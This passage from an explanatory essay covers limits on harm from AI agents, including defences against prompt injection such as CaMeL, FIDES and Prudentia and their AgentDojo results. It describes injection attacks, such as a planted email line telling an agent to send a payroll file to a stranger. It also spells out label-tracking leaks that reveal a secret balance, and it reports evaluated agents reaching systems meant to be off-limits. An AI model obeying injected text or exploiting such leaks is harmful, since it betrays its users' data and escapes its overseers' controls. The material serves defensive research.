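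When R is above 1, a single alteration can reach a large share of the network. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, analyse a network in which every component can alter every other. Their formula implies that in a large network with an R of 1.5, the first alteration has a 58% chance of spreading to about 58% of the components. Otherwise it dies out after reaching only a few.

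The limit of 1/(1 − R) requires R to hold for each component, not just on average. Suppose a central server connects to 10,000 computers, and an altered machine alters each machine it connects to with probability 0.005. On average, the server alters 50 machines and an ordinary computer alters 0.005. The average R over all the machines is about 0.01, which would suggest an expected total of about 1.01 altered machines, but if the server is altered first, the expected total is 51.

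Requiring R below 1 for every component closely resembles Dobrushin's condition for random updates. Draief and colleagues use a less strict test for uneven networks. They multiply the probability of spread along one connection by the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections, which measures how fast the number of possible paths grows with their length. If the product is below 1, the expected total number of components affected, starting from one, is at most √n/(1 − product), where n is the size of the network. In the central server example, the eigenvalue is 100 and the product is 0.5, so the limit is about 200 machines.

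Researchers have begun to apply this mathematics to groups of language models. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a model of this kind to the spread of errors among cooperating agents. In the fitted model, as in the data, errors quickly reach nearly all agents in groups that are densely connected or have a central hub, and build up more slowly in decentralised groups. But one of the two equations tested often gave a recovery rate of zero, so the estimates depend on the choice of equation. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines the results to predict how strongly errors spread through the whole system. Its evidence concerns relative strength, so it can help a designer choose between two systems but doesn't prove an upper limit on the spread of errors in either.

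R can also change with conditions, as it did when demand rose slightly for the ten servers sharing traffic. An attacker can increase R by writing a message that persuades each agent to pass it on.

For the worst case, we can drop the probabilities and use a dependency graph, which has an arrow from one component to another wherever the first can alter the second. An alteration can affect only the components reachable by following arrows from where it began. This holds for every attack that uses only the graph's arrows, and a computer can find the reachable components quickly even in a large graph.

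The worst case can be far above the average. Suppose 1,000 components form a ring, and a change to one has a 0.5 probability of altering the next. A change to one component then alters about 2 on average, including the first, but it could reach all 1,000. If each altered component costs £100, the expected damage is about £200 and the worst case is £100,000. If a designer cuts the ring into ten separate chains of 100, a change can reach at most 100 components, and the worst case falls to £10,000. Dividing a service into cells similarly removes links between components. A staged release leaves the links in place but gives operators time to stop the spread.

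The graph can omit a path of influence, just as the model of the `/work` folder omitted symbolic links. Two agents with no direct connection may both read a shared document, and if the graph leaves out the arrows through that document, it will show the agents as isolated from each other.

### Pricing the harm

Most limits on an agent are not measured in money. A quota of ten deletions, for example, counts a scratch file and a payroll database equally, just as Hamming distance counts all bits equally. To protect the database, the designer has to forbid deleting it or give it a higher weight, and both require knowing that it matters.

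A spending limit may not cover all the harm either. The office-supplies agent cannot spend more than £100, but paying £100 to an organisation under sanctions could lead to a much larger fine. Waghmare and Sufi likewise don't treat reversibility as a substitute for judging severity, because an action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

The harm from disclosure is especially hard to price. An agent that can read at most 500 customer records a day can reveal at most 500 records from each day's reading. At £20 a record, the harm is capped at £10,000 a day. But if one record contains the address of a witness in hiding, £20 is far too low, and the quota doesn't stop the agent from reading that record.

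## Trials of isolation and influence limits on AI agents

A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose, but a forged invoice can still determine who gets the money. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email, a web page or a file, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the user. Since 2025, several teams have built agents designed to keep such text from controlling their actions, and have measured how much useful work these agents still do.

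### A plan written before anyone opens the email

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the budget meeting from Dana's latest email to the calendar and send Dana a confirmation. The email gives the date as 14 May, but an attacker has broken into Dana's account and added a line telling the agent to send the payroll file to a stranger and give the date as 21 May.

An ordinary agent reads the request and the email as one text, so the added line can affect everything it does afterwards. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. An interpreter carries out the plan and stores the quarantined model's answers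 in variables. Here the plan might be:

1. Fetch Dana's latest email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the date of the meeting, and store the answer as `date`.
3. Create a calendar event called "Budget meeting" on `date`.
4. Send Dana the message "See you on" followed by `date`.

The quarantined model may follow the planted line completely, but it can only return an answer to step 2. If that answer is "21 May", the rest of the plan runs with the wrong date.

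| Part of the run | Can the email change it? |
|---|---|
| Which tools run, and in what order | No |
| Whether the payroll file goes to a stranger | No, because no step sends it |
| Who receives the confirmation | No, if Dana's address comes from the user's own contacts |
| The title of the event | No |
| The date in the calendar | Yes |
| The date in the confirmation | Yes |

The design prevents the email from influencing which actions the agent chooses, but the email still supplies data those actions use. The date could be wrong even without an attacker, since Dana could mistype it or the quarantined model could misread it. If the plan accepts only dates in the coming year, the email can pass only about 8.5 bits, but a wrong date may still cause the user to miss the meeting.

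*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of both facts. In an agent divided this way, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can change what an existing call sends. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

CaMeL therefore also tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. For a tagged version of the notes example, the paper proves that the reply never goes out, whatever the quarantined model does. An attacker who can see the refused requests and their contents may still learn something about the notes.

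A policy could also refuse any calendar date that came from an email. This would block the false date but also the true one, because the date appears nowhere else. For each such value, the designer has to accept the sender's influence, ask a person to check, or give up the task.

### What FIDES hides and what it proves

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the plan develop as the agent works. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. If the planning model read one untrusted email, everything it wrote afterwards would be untrusted, and the policy would block any consequential action, such as a payment.

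To avoid this, FIDES replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

Some tasks require more than this. If the user says "create an event if any of my last three emails asks for a meeting", the planning model has to find out whether one does. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no, and then show that answer to the planning model. The sender of an email can then affect whether the agent creates an event, but this one bit leaves little room for a new instruction. (The version that Costa and colleagues tested did not enforce such restricted answers, because most of the test tasks didn't need them.)

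For secrets, they prove a property called explicit secrecy. It requires that if the tool calls from any run are applied to two databases that differ only in secret data, the public data comes out the same in both. This is weaker than noninterference, under which nothing one party does can change what another observes.

Explicit secrecy holds the sequence of calls fixed. Suppose an agent posts "approved" on a public page if someone's salary exceeds £100,000, and "refused" otherwise. Each post contains a fixed word, so explicit secrecy permits it, but readers learn whether the salary exceeds £100,000. Noninterference would forbid the post, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents because it would essentially rule out public actions after any step that might read a secret. Their proof also treats the language model as deterministic and leaves out timing.

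Neither system guarantees that the plan is right, since the planning model can misunderstand the user.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table gives the share of tasks solved with OpenAI's o1 model when there were no attacks. The averages weight the four environments equally.

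| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70% | 48% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 96% | 37.5% | 56% |
| Slack | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

With the older GPT-4o, the ordinary agent also averaged 84%, but FIDES averaged only 50%.

Part of this loss comes from hiding text, because models make mistakes when they handle variables they can't read, and the rest comes from the policy checks. GPT-4o lost about 24 percentage points to hidden text and another 11 to the checks. The better model, o1, lost only 6 points to hidden text but 17 to the checks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policy is meant to prevent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, expects its loss to shrink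 as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely for the loss from hidden text, but the loss from policy checks will shrink only if designers find policies that refuse fewer harmless actions.

In attack tests using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. They don't count attacks that only alter the text of an answer, such as an instruction to praise a particular holiday destination.

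The score of zero also depends on the test's labels, which marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The result is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance where attacks will come from.

The payment policy also checked only whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to pay, not the labels on the amount and the recipient. If a user asked the agent to pay an invoice, a forged account number could pass this check.

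Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

### Later systems and their scores

The comparison with an unprotected agent may overstate how much these limits reduce an agent's usefulness. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that commercial agents often ask a person to approve consequential actions, whereas the benchmark lets the unprotected agent act without approval. They propose counting how many approvals an agent needs. Their system, Prudentia, gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Compared with FIDES, it completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without approvals and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

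Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole email as trusted. If the email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job and the user doesn't notice it, the agent can carry that out too. The researchers counted approvals by assuming that people approve everything a harmless task requires, so the count does not measure how often people would catch an attack.

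Stricter control of data can reduce the share of tasks an agent solves. In *SPA* (2026), an agent without information-flow checks solved 53% of AgentDojo tasks, and four attacks succeeded. With the checks, no attack succeeded in 949 attacked runs, but the agent solved only 29% of tasks. The checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan used one tool's untrusted output as an input to a more sensitive tool. Copying a date from an email into a calendar follows the same pattern.

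The choice of policy greatly affects how many tasks an agent can solve. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied two policies to AgentDojo's standard agent. The agent solved 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where each piece of data came from. It solved 83.7% with a simpler defence, in which a language model picks the tools the agent may use before the agent starts. But that defence does not guarantee anything about how the agent uses those tools, and 20 attacks got past it in Costa and colleagues' tests.

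CaMeL had no general proof that its tracking of data was sound. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a leak. Suppose a bank balance is secret, and a plan does the following:

1. Set `rich` and `quiet` to true.
2. If the balance is above £10,000, set `quiet` to false.
3. If `quiet` is true, set `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, send an email to an outsider.

If the balance is high, `quiet` becomes false and gets a secret label. Step 3 then does nothing. CaMeL updates labels only in branches that run, so `rich` keeps its public label. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the code that retries a plan after a refusal. A refusal can depend on a secret bit, so repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

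They built a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run that code. The theorem accounts for a model's random choices, but not for what an observer learns from whether a run finishes. A computer checked the proof, and the theorem applies directly to the program that runs the agent.

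On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the new agent solved about as many as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Two of 1,296 attacks on the new agent succeeded. Attacks can still succeed because a theorem about labels does not guarantee that a designer has forbidden every action that counts as harmful in the benchmark.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system turns the privileged model's plan into a finite-state machine and checks it before any tool runs. A rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. The machine allows a loop to repeat any number of times, which makes it a sound abstraction of the loop but causes some false alarms. If the check fails, the system describes the forbidden path to the language model and asks for a better plan.

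Isolation and influence limits don't guarantee that the values in an agent's tool calls are right. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested 50 attacks that put a wrong value, such as a different recipient or file path, into a tool call. A check modelled on CaMeL's blocked all of them but let only 68% of harmless tasks finish. A second check, which compared each value with the user's intention, also blocked all of them and let every harmless task finish, but the researchers had supplied the correct intention. On 20 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo, each check let 75% finish.

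Some tasks depend on the agent's judgement of untrusted text. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews papers. A submission can contain text that raises its score without giving the agent any command. The agent has to read the submission to do its job, so isolation can't prevent this. Restricting what the score can trigger could still limit the damage.

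### Specifying the environment

A proof about an agent's actions also needs a description of the software those actions affect. AI is making proofs about such software easier to produce. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and Theorem in which a Claude agent writes proofs that open-source programs never crash, and a separate proof checker confirms them. The project covered 239 test programs for 123 software libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

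Each proof covers one of these test programs for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. But a test program typically uses its library in only one way. In an example from Lim and colleagues, this hides a bug in a library that lets a program read a block of data in pieces. If the block has 64 bytes and the program requests 40 bytes twice, only 24 remain for the second request. But the library checks that request against the full 64, so it copies 40 bytes, including 16 from memory outside the block.

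The test program reads from the block only once, starting at the beginning. The remaining length there equals the full length, so the bug never appears. The proof that this program never crashes is correct, but an agent that used the library normally could still trigger the bug.

Calling the library's functions in random order would include mistakes by the caller, such as reading from a block that is no longer open. Lim and colleagues instead have an AI agent work out the rules for correct use from the code and its documentation. The agent then writes a test program that turns its input into any sequence of calls the rules allow. A proof about this program would cover every caller that follows the rules.

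They checked such programs for 29 libraries by hand and published them as challenges for others to prove. Those proofs will be harder because they must cover call sequences of any length. They will also depend on the rules being complete, just as the `/work` folder proof depended on including symbolic links.

Another approach is to write the environment as a program, often called a code world model, that computes the next state from the current state and an action. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared this with asking a language model to predict each state. They used three small simulated worlds, such as a queue of patients, whose exact rules they knew. The programs matched the true states throughout all 24 runs of 20 steps, while the language model made at least one mistake in every run.

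A correct program has no errors that build up from step to step. But the verification in these experiments shows only that a program runs and keeps certain declared rules, such as a queue never having a negative length. It doesn't prove that the program describes the real environment. When a small language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none was right in every branch. (The lead researcher works for Quome, the company that publishes the software.)

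### Running an exact copy

Software can sometimes serve as its own model, so nobody has to write one. A program and its data can be copied bit for bit, unlike a draughty water tank. Before an agent reorganises a company's files, its operator can let it work on a copy and check the result. If the result is acceptable, the operator confirms that nobody has changed the original files in the meantime, then applies the recorded changes to them. Running the agent again on the original files would not be safe, because it might act differently.

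This removes the error between model and system, so the operator needs no metric or margin. But like any test, it covers only the runs the operator tries.

An exact copy is also impossible when the outcome depends on people. If an agent negotiates with a supplier, the operator can't copy the supplier's reactions. An actor or a language model can stand in for the supplier, but the test then relies on an approximate model again, and nobody knows how to bound its errors. The same is true of a website with live users, who respond to each change the agent makes.

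Outside services are also hard to copy. A bank will not provide a copy of its servers and its other customers' accounts. It may offer a test version, but the real service may block a payment that the test version accepts. Even a company's own service is hard to copy under realistic load, as Microsoft's November outage showed.

Connecting the copy to the real service would make the test more realistic, but the test would then have real effects that restoring the copy would not undo. *APPA* (2026), which confines untrusted text to separate branches of an agent's work, does not undo a branch's effects on outside systems. Separation from those systems can also fail. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached outside systems that were meant to be inaccessible to them.

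### ARIA's trial with attackers

ARIA is testing whether AI can make proofs practical for the components that enforce such boundaries. Its May 2026 call offers £20 million for three to six teams of builders and one independent team of attackers. The proposed targets include software that guards critical infrastructure networks, systems that run AI models, and tools that check proofs.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. The builders have six weeks to write a component and prove its key security properties. The attackers, who can watch the whole process, then have one week to break it. In the last week, the builders study the attackers' report and choose their next target. ARIA planned to start the first projects on 1 September 2026 and finish them by the end of November 2027, which leaves time for about eight cycles.

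The trial includes attackers because a correct proof can still rest on a bad specification. ARIA lists three ways this can happen: the specification may be incomplete, the description of possible attacks may omit a real one, or an assumption about the underlying system may fail in use. A successful attack would help show which of these went wrong. A failed attack would be weaker evidence of security than in the HACMS trials, because these attackers have one week instead of six.
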